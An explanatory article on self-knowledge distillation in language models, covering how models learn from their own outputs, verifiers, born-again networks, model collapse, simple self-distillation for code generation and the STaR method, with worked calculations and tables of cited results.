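# Language models that teach themselves: self-knowledge distillation without an external teacher

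## What it means for a model to teach itself

Self-knowledge distillation trains a language model on its own outputs. The model writes answers to a set of questions, some procedure filters, scores or rewrites the answers, and further training shifts the model towards the result. Researchers call the source of a training signal the teacher and the model being trained the student. The teacher is usually a separate, stronger model, but here one model has both roles. Many of these methods produce better models, even though a student can hardly copy from itself something it lacks, so a recurring question is where the improvement comes from.

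### How a language model writes and learns

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. For any stretch of text, it gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program writes by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same question can end differently. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "the" follows "all" with probability 0.77, then "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability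 of a whole answer or chain of reasoning is calculated in the same way.

A setting called temperature controls how varied the samples are. The network first computes a raw score z for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. The scores in the example are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Jurafsky and Martin calculate that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers "that" to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" is 0.95, and at 10 the four tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

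The scores come from the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the training program goes through an enormous body of text and, at each position, changes the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that came next. It does this by trying to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

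Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers to copy. The model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. When the score comes from an automatic check of correctness, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Distillation with two models

Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out to transfer what a large network, or a group of networks, had learned into one small enough to serve to many users. It observed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry a lot of information. A classifier might give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one it gives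 to a carrot. The label "BMW" alone contains none of this information. The small network was therefore trained to reproduce the large network's full set of probabilities, called soft targets, with the temperature raised in both networks so that the tiny probabilities would affect training.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained on soft targets, the probabilities that the large network gave to each digit. Even when every 3 was left out of the transfer data, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after a single bias term was corrected. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

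*GLiDE*, a recent system that chooses among fixed options, shows the same thing on a scale one can take in at a glance. In *GLiDE* (2026) a label records only that option A is right, while a soft target such as (0.70, 0.05, 0.25, 0.00) also records that C is a plausible alternative and D is not. To train on such a target one needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities p lie from the teacher's probabilities q. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

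KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i)

The measure is zero when the two distributions agree. For the target above, it is 0.64 (with natural logarithms) if the student gives each of the four options 0.25, and infinite if the student puts everything on A, because the target gives B and C some probability. If q and p are exchanged, the measure mainly penalises a student for putting probability where the teacher has little, and penalises it much less for dropping alternatives. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call these two versions the forward and the reverse KL, and apply them to language models token by token.

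Many teachers are available only as a paid service that returns text without probabilities. A student can still learn from such a teacher by fine-tuning on its written answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which is about protecting models from this kind of copying, describes reasoning text from the strongest models as routine training material for smaller open ones. The student's improvement in these cases comes from the stronger teacher.

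### The definition

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, sort the ways of getting training material out of a language model into six groups, the last of which they call self-knowledge. In it "the same model acts both as the teacher and the student", and improves by refining its own earlier outputs. They give two motives. The method avoids dependence on a stronger and often proprietary teacher. It may also let a model get past the ceiling that such a teacher sets. In a notation slightly simplified from theirs, the training material is

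D(sk) = {(x, y, φ(x, y)) : x from S, y from p_S(y | I ⊕ x)}

S is a set of seed material, typically questions or tasks, and x is one item from it. I is an instruction or template, such as a request to reason step by step. The sign ⊕ joins two pieces of text, so I ⊕ x is the complete prompt. p_S is the student's probability distribution over responses, where the subscript stands for "student" and is unrelated to the set S. The vertical bar means "given", and y is a response sampled from this distribution. The function φ processes the response before training, for example by checking, scoring, ranking or rewriting it. D(sk), where "sk" stands for self-knowledge, is the resulting set of triples, each containing a question, a response and the result of the processing.

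The self-knowledge formula is nearly the same as the one Xu and colleagues give for feedback from a stronger teacher. The student writes y in both, but the teacher version's feedback function also depends on θ_T, the teacher's weights. Removing θ_T more or less gives the self-knowledge formula. "Self" therefore means that the student wrote the answers and that φ involves no second language model. The student does not have to judge its own work. The survey allows "external tools or the student itself" to govern φ, so a program that compares results with an answer key qualifies, as does the model's opinion of its own answer. Anything of either kind that judges whether an output is right is called a verifier.

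The formula also defines the training data without specifying how to train on it or how many rounds to run. A researcher can fine-tune on the responses that φ keeps, match probability distributions, use φ as the reward in reinforcement learning, or train on rankings, so that a preferred response gains probability relative to a rejected one. The procedure can run once, or each improved student can write the next batch. Reinforced Self-Training, one of the survey's examples, alternates a "Grow" stage, in which the model samples responses, with an "Improve" stage, in which a scoring function filters them and the model trains on the rest. Researchers who repeat the procedure must also choose between training on text from the current student (on-policy) and text from an earlier version (off-policy), since older responses become less representative of the student as it changes.

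Methods that fit the definition may therefore have little in common except that the model generates y itself, and a result for one may not hold for another. The term "self-knowledge distillation" also has an older use. *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation* (2022) applies it to attempts to save the resources a large teacher requires by having the student supply the soft targets.

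### A worked example

Suppose a model can write only four chains of reasoning for an arithmetic problem, two that reach the right answer and two that do not. Let φ be a perfect verifier, which scores a right chain 1 and a wrong chain 0. We multiply the model's probability for each chain by its score, then divide by the sum of these products, here 0.3, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

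| Chain of reasoning | Probability before | Verdict | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B, right | 0.1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C, wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D, wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of exact filter as the ideal result of training with a verifier. Of all distributions that always answer correctly, the filtered one is closest to the original model in KL divergence. A is still twice as probable as B. The divergence depends only on how often the original model was right, which here was 30% of the time, so it equals −log 0.3, or about 1.2.

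A single attempt now succeeds every time, where it used to succeed three times in ten, and no stronger model took part. But the information that made the difference came from the verifier. Nothing in the four original probabilities marks A and B as right. The most probable chain was a wrong one, and a rule that kept the model's most frequent answer would have kept a wrong answer too. A filter that let everything through would have returned the same four numbers, and one with its verdicts reversed would have produced a model that always fails, by exactly the same arithmetic. What the model contributed was the chains of reasoning themselves, of which the verifier wrote not a word. (Real verifiers also make mistakes, which the example ignores.)

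If a fifth chain were right, and perhaps more elegant than the others, but the model gave it probability zero, the filter would multiply zero by one and get zero. However good the verifier, this method cannot teach a chain that the model never produces. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability is never exactly zero, because softmax gives every token, and therefore every possible answer, some positive probability. In practice, though, a right answer can be too rare to sample. If it turns up once in a million samples, 8,192 attempts have less than a 1% chance of containing it. And 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

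An exact filter raises the probability of every correct chain by the same factor (here 1/0.3, or about 3.3), so the chance of at least one success in a fixed number of attempts cannot fall, though it can in real training. Wu and colleagues compared models question by question before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, allowing a thousand or more attempts per question on most tests. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions on which its starting model had found no solution, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. The starting model may have been able to solve the 48, but too rarely for a solution to appear. The 175 are harder to reconcile with a filter that only removes errors.

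Kruszewski and colleagues attribute such losses to the update. They argue that standard reinforcement learning in effect minimises the reverse KL to the filtered distribution, so it tends to concentrate probability on some of the right answers and neglect others. In the example, it might end with nearly all the probability on A. Fine-tuning on samples from the starting model, filtered by the same verifier, corresponds to minimising the forward KL, which keeps more of the variety but allows more errors.

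### How much comes from outside

If the verifier supplies the information, then "no external teacher" can mean several things, depending on what stands behind φ.

At one end, φ consists of the model alone. The model may keep the reasoning that leads to its most frequent answer, or grade its own responses when prompted to. People normally still supply the questions and the instruction I, and the weights already hold whatever the model learned in pretraining. Such a loop can add computation. For example, one of the teachers in *GLiDE* is a version of the base model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the student learns to give the resulting probabilities without the reasoning. But *GLiDE* also uses outside information, since it trains on the correct options with a weight of 0.3, against 0.7 for the soft targets.

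An answer key brings in more outside information, because somebody has already solved the problems. φ compares the final result of each response with the key and returns a yes or a no, so the model must still work out how to reach the answer. Using a key also limits training to questions whose answers people know.

Tests can check a model's code without a reference solution, though someone still has to write the tests. Proof assistants such as Lean, which Kruszewski and colleagues used for their experiments, can even check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. A program can also return an error message, which gives the student much more information than a simple fail result.

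Human demonstrations bring in the most from outside the model, since they supply whole responses, including their content, method and style. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains a model to tell its own responses from ones written by people, and Xu and colleagues still classify this as self-knowledge. No stronger language model is involved, but the people who wrote the demonstrations are teachers in the ordinary sense, so it would be odd to credit the improvement to the model alone.

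Outside help can come before the response is finished. Song and Zheng describe methods in which the teacher is a version of the student that is also shown a solution, a demonstration or some feedback, and the teacher's predictions serve as the training signal. They call the added information privileged because the student will not normally have it when it is used.

All of this concerns only the training loop, not the model's earlier history. ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. ProRL's own training used no external teacher, but it improved some abilities that the model had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

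### Two neighbouring subjects

Here "self-knowledge" means only training material that a model draws from its own outputs. The term can also suggest a model's awareness of what it knows, for instance whether it is right about nine times in ten when it states a confidence of 90%. That is a separate field of research, although the techniques can overlap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds its training targets from groups of 50 sampled responses to a question. Each target combines whether one response was right with a value shared by the whole group. As in self-knowledge distillation, the training material comes from the model's own outputs, but the aim is to make the model state its confidence accurately, not to improve its answers.

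A model can also improve an answer without any training, by criticising and rewriting a draft or by producing twenty answers and returning the most common one. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups these methods with training, under a scheme in which a model evaluates itself and then updates either its response or itself. The distinction matters for distillation because prompting changes only the text the network is working on. The weights stay the same, so the next user to ask the same question starts from the old model. In distillation, the model is trained on the better answers, which changes its weights.

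## Training on one's own unchecked predictions

The simplest φ returns every response unchanged. In the arithmetic example, a filter that let everything through gave back the probabilities it started with, and training behaves in the same way. Suppose a model samples a token v with probability p(v), at temperature 1, and then trains on it. Averaged over all the tokens it might have drawn, the update to the weights is proportional to

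Σ_v p(v) ∇log p(v) = Σ_v ∇p(v) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the weights must move to raise a quantity fastest. The first step holds because ∇log p(v) equals ∇p(v)/p(v), and the second because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are. Each sampled token changes the weights, but the changes cancel on average. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that self-training in this pure form gives a model no signal.

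Yet researchers have trained models on their own unchecked predictions and produced better models, and sometimes much worse ones. In each case the training differed from the pure form. These differences, such as starting the student from new random weights or using a small sample, account for most of the results.

### A student identical to its teacher

Pseudo-label self-training is older than today's language models. A classifier learns from a small labelled set, predicts labels for a larger unlabelled set, and then trains on those predictions as if people had supplied them. Even when nobody checks the predictions, the labels differ from the probabilities the classifier produced. If it gives a picture a 0.6 probability of showing a cat, the pseudo-label "cat" sets the target probability to 1, so training makes the classifier more confident in its guess, whether or not the guess is right.

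Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, kept the full probabilities. They trained an image classifier until it stopped improving, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from new random weights, to match the first network's probabilities on the same images. They called students trained this way born-again networks. Their clearest results came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives test errors in percent for four sizes of DenseNet, a common type of image network.

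| Network | Teacher | Student | Student also given true labels | Student with shuffled wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.43 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 16.34 |

Every student beat its teacher, and the smallest student nearly equalled a teacher with almost eight times as many parameters. The students did better without the true labels than with them. They could do without the labels because the teachers classified nearly all of their training images correctly, so the teachers' predicted probabilities already contained the labels.

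For the last column, Furlanello and colleagues kept the teacher's top probability in place and shuffled the rest among the wrong classes. The target for an image of a BMW might then give more probability to "carrot" than to another vehicle. Hinton and colleagues had attributed the value of soft targets to the resemblances between classes that shuffling removes. Shuffling reduced the students' gains, but all four still outperformed their teachers.

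Other results were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, five of eight students improved on their teachers and three did slightly worse, including the largest network of each type. On CIFAR-100, training further generations brought small, uneven gains that soon levelled off. Two small language models also improved, but only when the student also trained on the true next word. One went from a test perplexity of 71.87 to 68.56 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better). Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the true next word was needed because the teacher language models, unlike the image classifiers, were still far from fitting the training data. If so, a student can do well on its teacher's predictions alone when the teacher already fits the training data closely, but otherwise it also needs the true answers.

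Furlanello and colleagues got their lowest errors by averaging the predictions of several generations. A survey, *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), reports a later finding that such a group beats a single network but does no better than the same number of networks trained separately from scratch. The gain from averaging therefore came from training more networks.

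### Stronger regularisation, or more features

Regularisation is pressure on a model to prefer simpler functions, so that it does not fit the noise in its data. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, argue that each round of self-distillation adds more of it. They study a problem that allows exact calculation, in which one looks for the smoothest curve that passes within a fixed tolerance of some noisy points. The data split into independent directions, which one can picture as patterns running from gentle bends to rapid wiggles. Each direction has a strength d, and fitting the curve multiplies the data's component in that direction by

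d / (c + d)

where c is a positive number that sets the weight of the smoothness penalty. In self-distillation the fitted values become the data for the next round, so the same thing happens to them again.

If c is 1, a strong direction with d = 9 keeps 0.9 of its size in each round, and a weak one with d = 3/7 keeps 0.3. After three rounds, 0.729 of the strong direction remains and 0.027 of the weak one, so the ratio between these fractions has grown from 3 after the first round to 27. If the strong direction carries the real pattern and the weak one mostly noise, the curve has improved without any new information about the points. The improvement comes from the method's built-in assumption that smooth curves are more likely to be right. However, the strong direction keeps shrinking even after the noise has gone, and after ten rounds only 0.35 of it remains.

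In the full theory, c grows from round to round. As the values shrink, c must be larger for the curve to use up the same tolerance, so each round shrinks them more strongly than the last. Eventually a flat line at zero lies within the tolerance, and every later round returns that line. In Mobahi and colleagues' example, with eleven noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after four fits. They then ran chains of more than ten rounds on image-classification networks. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round, while accuracy on test images first rose and then declined.

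Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give a different explanation, which depends on the student starting from new random weights. Suppose a network can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, and 80% of car pictures show both, 10% only the wheels and 10% only the headlights. The network soon learns one of the two features, depending on its initial weights. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the pictures correctly, and those pictures then hardly affect the weights any more. The network memorises the remaining 10% one by one from incidental details. It never learns the second feature, so it scores 100% on the training set but 90% on new pictures.

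A second network that would recognize cars only by their headlights if trained alone can also learn about wheels from a teacher that relies on them. The labels alone would not train it to detect wheels, but the teacher's probabilities do, because they vary with how wheel-like a picture is. For example, some cat pictures contain a faint trace of something like a wheel, and the teacher gives those a slightly higher probability of being cars. To reproduce such small differences, the student has to learn to detect wheels in addition to the headlights it learns on its own.

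Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for data of this kind with two features per class, a single network has an error of about 0.5μ, where μ is roughly the share of pictures that lack one of the features. After self-distillation the error is at most 0.26μ. A simple count gives nearly the same number, since teacher and student start with different features about half the time, and the student then ends up with both, which removes about half of the errors. A student distilled from many separately trained networks reaches 0.01μ. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 network averaged 71.7% accuracy by itself and 73.1% after self-distillation. A student distilled from ten networks reached 73.7%, and the ten networks together reached 76.9%.

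The two explanations differ on kernel methods, which only reweight a fixed set of features. Mobahi and colleagues developed their theory for these methods, so one might expect self-distillation to help there. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it generally didn't, although it clearly helped ordinary networks. This is evidence against regularisation as the full explanation, but doesn't refute it, because extra regularisation helps only a model that had too little.

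Neither explanation carries over easily to language models. Fine-tuning normally starts from the teacher's own weights, so the student has no separate random initialization that could lead it to learn features the teacher missed.

### Model collapse

Repetition can also do damage, even without a smoothness penalty. In the standard example, we draw 100 numbers from a Gaussian (the bell-shaped distribution defined by its mean and variance), fit a new Gaussian to them, draw 100 numbers from the new one, and continue. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample mean is closer to the sample than the true mean is, so this estimate is slightly too small on average. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n of the previous variance, or 99% when n is 100. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100,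 or about 37%, of the original. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance eventually goes to zero, while the mean settles at some constant.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the expected variance exactly right in every round, but the variance still goes to zero with probability one, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The errors multiply from round to round, and factors that average one do not cancel when multiplied. For example, if one round raises the variance by half and the next cuts it by half, three quarters of the original variance remains. The average stays up because the variance grows enormously in a few runs while it shrinks in nearly all the others.

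Models trained repeatedly on their own samples lose rare events first. A model that gives some phrase a probability of 1 in 100 has a 37% chance of not producing it in 100 samples. If the phrase is missing and the next model learns only from those samples, reproducing their frequencies exactly, it gives the phrase a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues call the whole process model collapse, in which a model first loses the tails of the original distribution and later barely resembles it.

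One test of the idea used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated a continuation for every 64-token block, and the next generation trained on those continuations. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, though they still did much better than a model with no fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, the increase was minor.

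The second result suggests a remedy, which is to keep the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, observe that most studies of collapse discard the old data in every round, whereas real collections of text mostly grow. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories, either replacing the previous stories with each model's output or adding that output to all the earlier stories, including the originals. The models became steadily worse at predicting held-out stories when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it accumulated. The larger training set was not the main reason, because models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories also deteriorated, though more slowly.

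For linear regression they can calculate the difference. If E is the error of the first model, the expected error after n rounds is

- replacement: E × n
- accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In round i the new batch makes up only 1/i of the data, so the effect of its noise on the squared error is scaled by 1/i². After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the original if each batch replaces the old data, and 1.63 times if the batches accumulate. Replacing the old data with ever larger synthetic sets gives about five times the original error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that error can stay bounded even in purely synthetic training if the sample grows fast enough. In its example of estimating a mean, doubling the sample every round limits the total error to twice that of the first estimate, but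 the tenth round alone would need 512 times as much data as the first.

Accumulating data doesn't fully prevent models from degrading. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image generators still got slowly worse and lost minor details such as glasses. The "real" stories in their language experiments were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they still protected the later models because they came from outside the loop.

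Replacing the data each round is the closer match to how people train language models on their own outputs in one respect, since many self-training methods generate a new batch with the latest model and drop the old one. In other respects, the experiments match that practice poorly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new network from scratch each round, so it learned only from that round's data, while a fine-tuned model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. Neither group filtered the outputs for quality. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their samples left out unusual text from the first round on.

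The larger difference is in what the experiments measure. Both test how well a model still predicts the original text, so any narrowing of its output counts as a loss and the best possible result is no change. When the goal is working programs, narrowing can be an improvement, for example if the model becomes less likely to make syntax errors.

### One round on unchecked code

Zhang and colleagues at Apple applied a method they called simple self-distillation to programming. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. They discarded empty answers and one-line stubs but never ran the programs or compared them with reference solutions. Then they fine-tuned the same model on the remaining solutions with the ordinary next-token objective.

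The table gives results for 131 problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of recent programming problems. Pass@k is the chance, in percent, that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |
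| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |

All six models improved. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained most on the hard problems, where pass@1 rose from 18.3% to 33.6% and pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1%. Its pass@1 also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an older set of 374 problems, so the result doesn't depend on one small test. Some of the other gains are less convincing. Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking improved by only 0.8 points on the older set. The overall gain of 5.3 points reported for GPT-OSS-20B can't be quite right, because the same table shows a gain of 3.3 points on easy problems, a loss of 0.8 on medium ones and a gain of 1.7 on hard ones, and an average can't be higher than all three.

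The training had side effects outside competitive programming. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on most other tests, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on a mathematics competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. Llama often answered mathematics questions with a block of code and no final number.

### The filter in the sampling settings

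Zhang and colleagues did not check the programs, but they did change how the model sampled them. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they used a temperature of 1.6 and cut off unlikely tokens at each step in two ways. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, here 20. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, here 0.8. All other tokens get a probability of zero, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The model therefore trained on an altered version of its own distribution, so the cancellation at the start of this section no longer applies. The settings in effect filter tokens instead of whole answers, using only the model's own probabilities.

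Cutting off unlikely tokens has different effects at different places in a program. After "if n ==" there is often only one sensible continuation, and Zhang and colleagues call such a place a lock. At the start of a function, either a loop or a recursive call might lead to a correct solution, and they call this a fork. Raising the temperature helps the model explore at forks but makes errors more likely at locks. Lowering it reduces errors at locks but limits exploration at forks.

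They built a toy model with 16 tokens to show how training eases this conflict. At a lock, the right token has a probability of 0.75 and the other fifteen share the rest. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 with a top-p of 0.85 leaves two tokens and raises the right one's probability to 0.948. At a fork, where the probabilities are more even, the same settings leave five tokens. A student trained on these samples can use a high temperature because it is now less likely to pick a wrong token at a lock. To succeed, the toy model has to get through one fork and three locks after a correct first step. Training raised its best chance of success from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the temperature that gives this best chance rose from 0.64 to 2.09.

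If the improvement comes from the settings, adjusting how the original model samples might produce it without training. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct and never got above 43.5%. They argue that a sampler has to apply one temperature and one cut-off everywhere, while training can change locks and forks separately. This argument is not conclusive, because a student that had learned its targets perfectly would behave exactly like the original model with its probabilities adjusted twice at every token, first with the training settings and then with the test settings. Their temperature sweep did not include such a two-stage sampler, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain required changing the weights.

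Another experiment suggests that the weights did matter. Zhang and colleagues raised the training temperature to 2.0 and removed the cut-offs. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, and many drifted into multilingual gibberish. A model fine-tuned on this material still reached 48.1% on a single attempt. Correct programs are very unlikely to have been the main source of that improvement. The theory doesn't fully explain it either, because a model that learned this data perfectly would behave like the original model at a higher temperature, and changing the temperature had barely helped in the sweep.

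Whatever the full explanation, the training used no information about which programs work. The original model already solved 31% of the hard problems within five attempts, and training made such abilities easier to reach, an effect related to what other researchers call sharpening. A stricter test of new abilities is whether a model starts to solve problems it almost never solved before. *Phantom Gains* (2026) applied this test to mathematics, using training sets of equal size. Models trained on their own answers learned to solve between zero and two such problems, even when the training data had been filtered with an answer key. Models trained on an external teacher's answers learned to solve between eight and eleven.

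Training a model on its own unchecked outputs doesn't always help. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), in which a model checks its solutions before training on them, found that skipping the check could make the model worse.

Zhang and colleagues' method uses a single round, and a second may not add as much. Suppose a fork has five options with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and a perfect student trains on samples drawn with a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 1. The first round removes the fifth option. This raises the probabilities of the other four, so the top three now reach 0.8 and the second round removes the fourth. With these numbers, later rounds remove nothing more, but either lost option might have led to the only correct program. Larger samples don't prevent this loss, because it comes from the sampling rule and not from chance. In a Gaussian simulation, *ForTIFAI*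 (2025) drew 10,000 samples per round, enough to make the ordinary shrinkage negligible, but with a slight bias in the sampling, the variance still collapsed within a few rounds.

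## The first language-model loops: answer keys, majority votes and self-written tasks

In 2022, three groups of researchers trained language models on the models' own writing after filtering it with simple rules. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer in an answer key. LMSI (Language Model Self-Improved) had no answer key, so it kept the reasoning that led to the model's most common answer. In Self-Instruct, the model wrote both the tasks and the answers, and nothing checked whether the answers were right. These models are long out of date, but current training still uses parts of all three methods.

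### STaR: keeping reasoning that reaches a known answer

Questions with answers are easy to find, but questions with written-out reasoning are expensive to collect. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write the missing reasoning itself. Each round has four steps:

1. The prompt shows the model a few worked examples, typically ten, and then a new question. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
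2. A program compares the answer with the key. If they match, the reasoning goes into the training set.
3. The model tries each failed question again, this time with the right answer marked in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning ends in that answer, it also goes into the training set, but without the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. Fine-tuning on this set produces a new model, which starts the next round.

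The fine-tuning in step 4 always starts from the original model, to avoid overfitting, and the latest model is used only to generate the training data. Here φ compares each answer with the answer key. The questions, the key and the worked examples come from outside the model.

The filter changes the calculation that gave an average update of zero for unchecked samples. If only right responses count, the average update is proportional to

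Σ_{y right} p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ_{y right} ∇p(y) = ∇P(right)

where P(right) is the total probability of all the right responses. The probabilities of the right responses don't have to add up to one, so the sum no longer cancels, and training raises the chance of a right answer. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is only an approximation because STaR takes the model's most probable continuation instead of a random sample, and makes many updates on the same batch.

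Without hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new training questions, because the filter can only keep what the model produces. Hints help because explaining a given answer is often easier than finding it.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They first had it add numbers of up to five digits, writing out each digit and carry. With worked examples but no training, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of all the sums right. A baseline trained on 10,000 sums without the working reached 76.3%. Without hints, the model learned one length at a time, doing badly on three-digit sums until it was good at two-digit ones. In a further experiment that added longer sums to the training data, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had not been trained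 on.

The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

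GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone used the same answer key as STaR, and used all of it, but scored 12.5 points lower on CommonsenseQA, so the key can't explain all of STaR's improvement. The rest came from the reasoning that GPT-J wrote, although part of the benefit may be that a STaR model works through a question before answering, while the other model answers at once. GPT-3, about thirty times larger than GPT-J, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

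Hints added very little on GSM8K, producing usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions. Apparently, GPT-J could rarely derive an answer even when the prompt contained it. The scores are now only of historical interest, since *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 93.0% on GSM8K for a model with only pretraining, given eight worked examples in the prompt.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

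STaR assumes that reasoning which ends in the right answer is better than reasoning which doesn't. But a CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple word association is right about 30% of the time. In one question, a squirrel runs home and a small dog barks up something. The model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". The answer is right, so this reasoning would pass STaR's filter.

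The fewer answer options a question has, the more lucky guesses pass the filter. Suppose a model reasons soundly on half of the questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, lucky guesses make up a sixth of the responses that pass (0.1 out of 0.6). With two options they make up a third, and when the answer can be any number there are hardly any. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor explanations, and they leave open how to filter these out. Sampling at a higher temperature to find more solutions made the results worse. It produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on the addition task the model's working drifted into nonsense.

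STaR may still have improved the average quality of the reasoning. In a small test, twenty people ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

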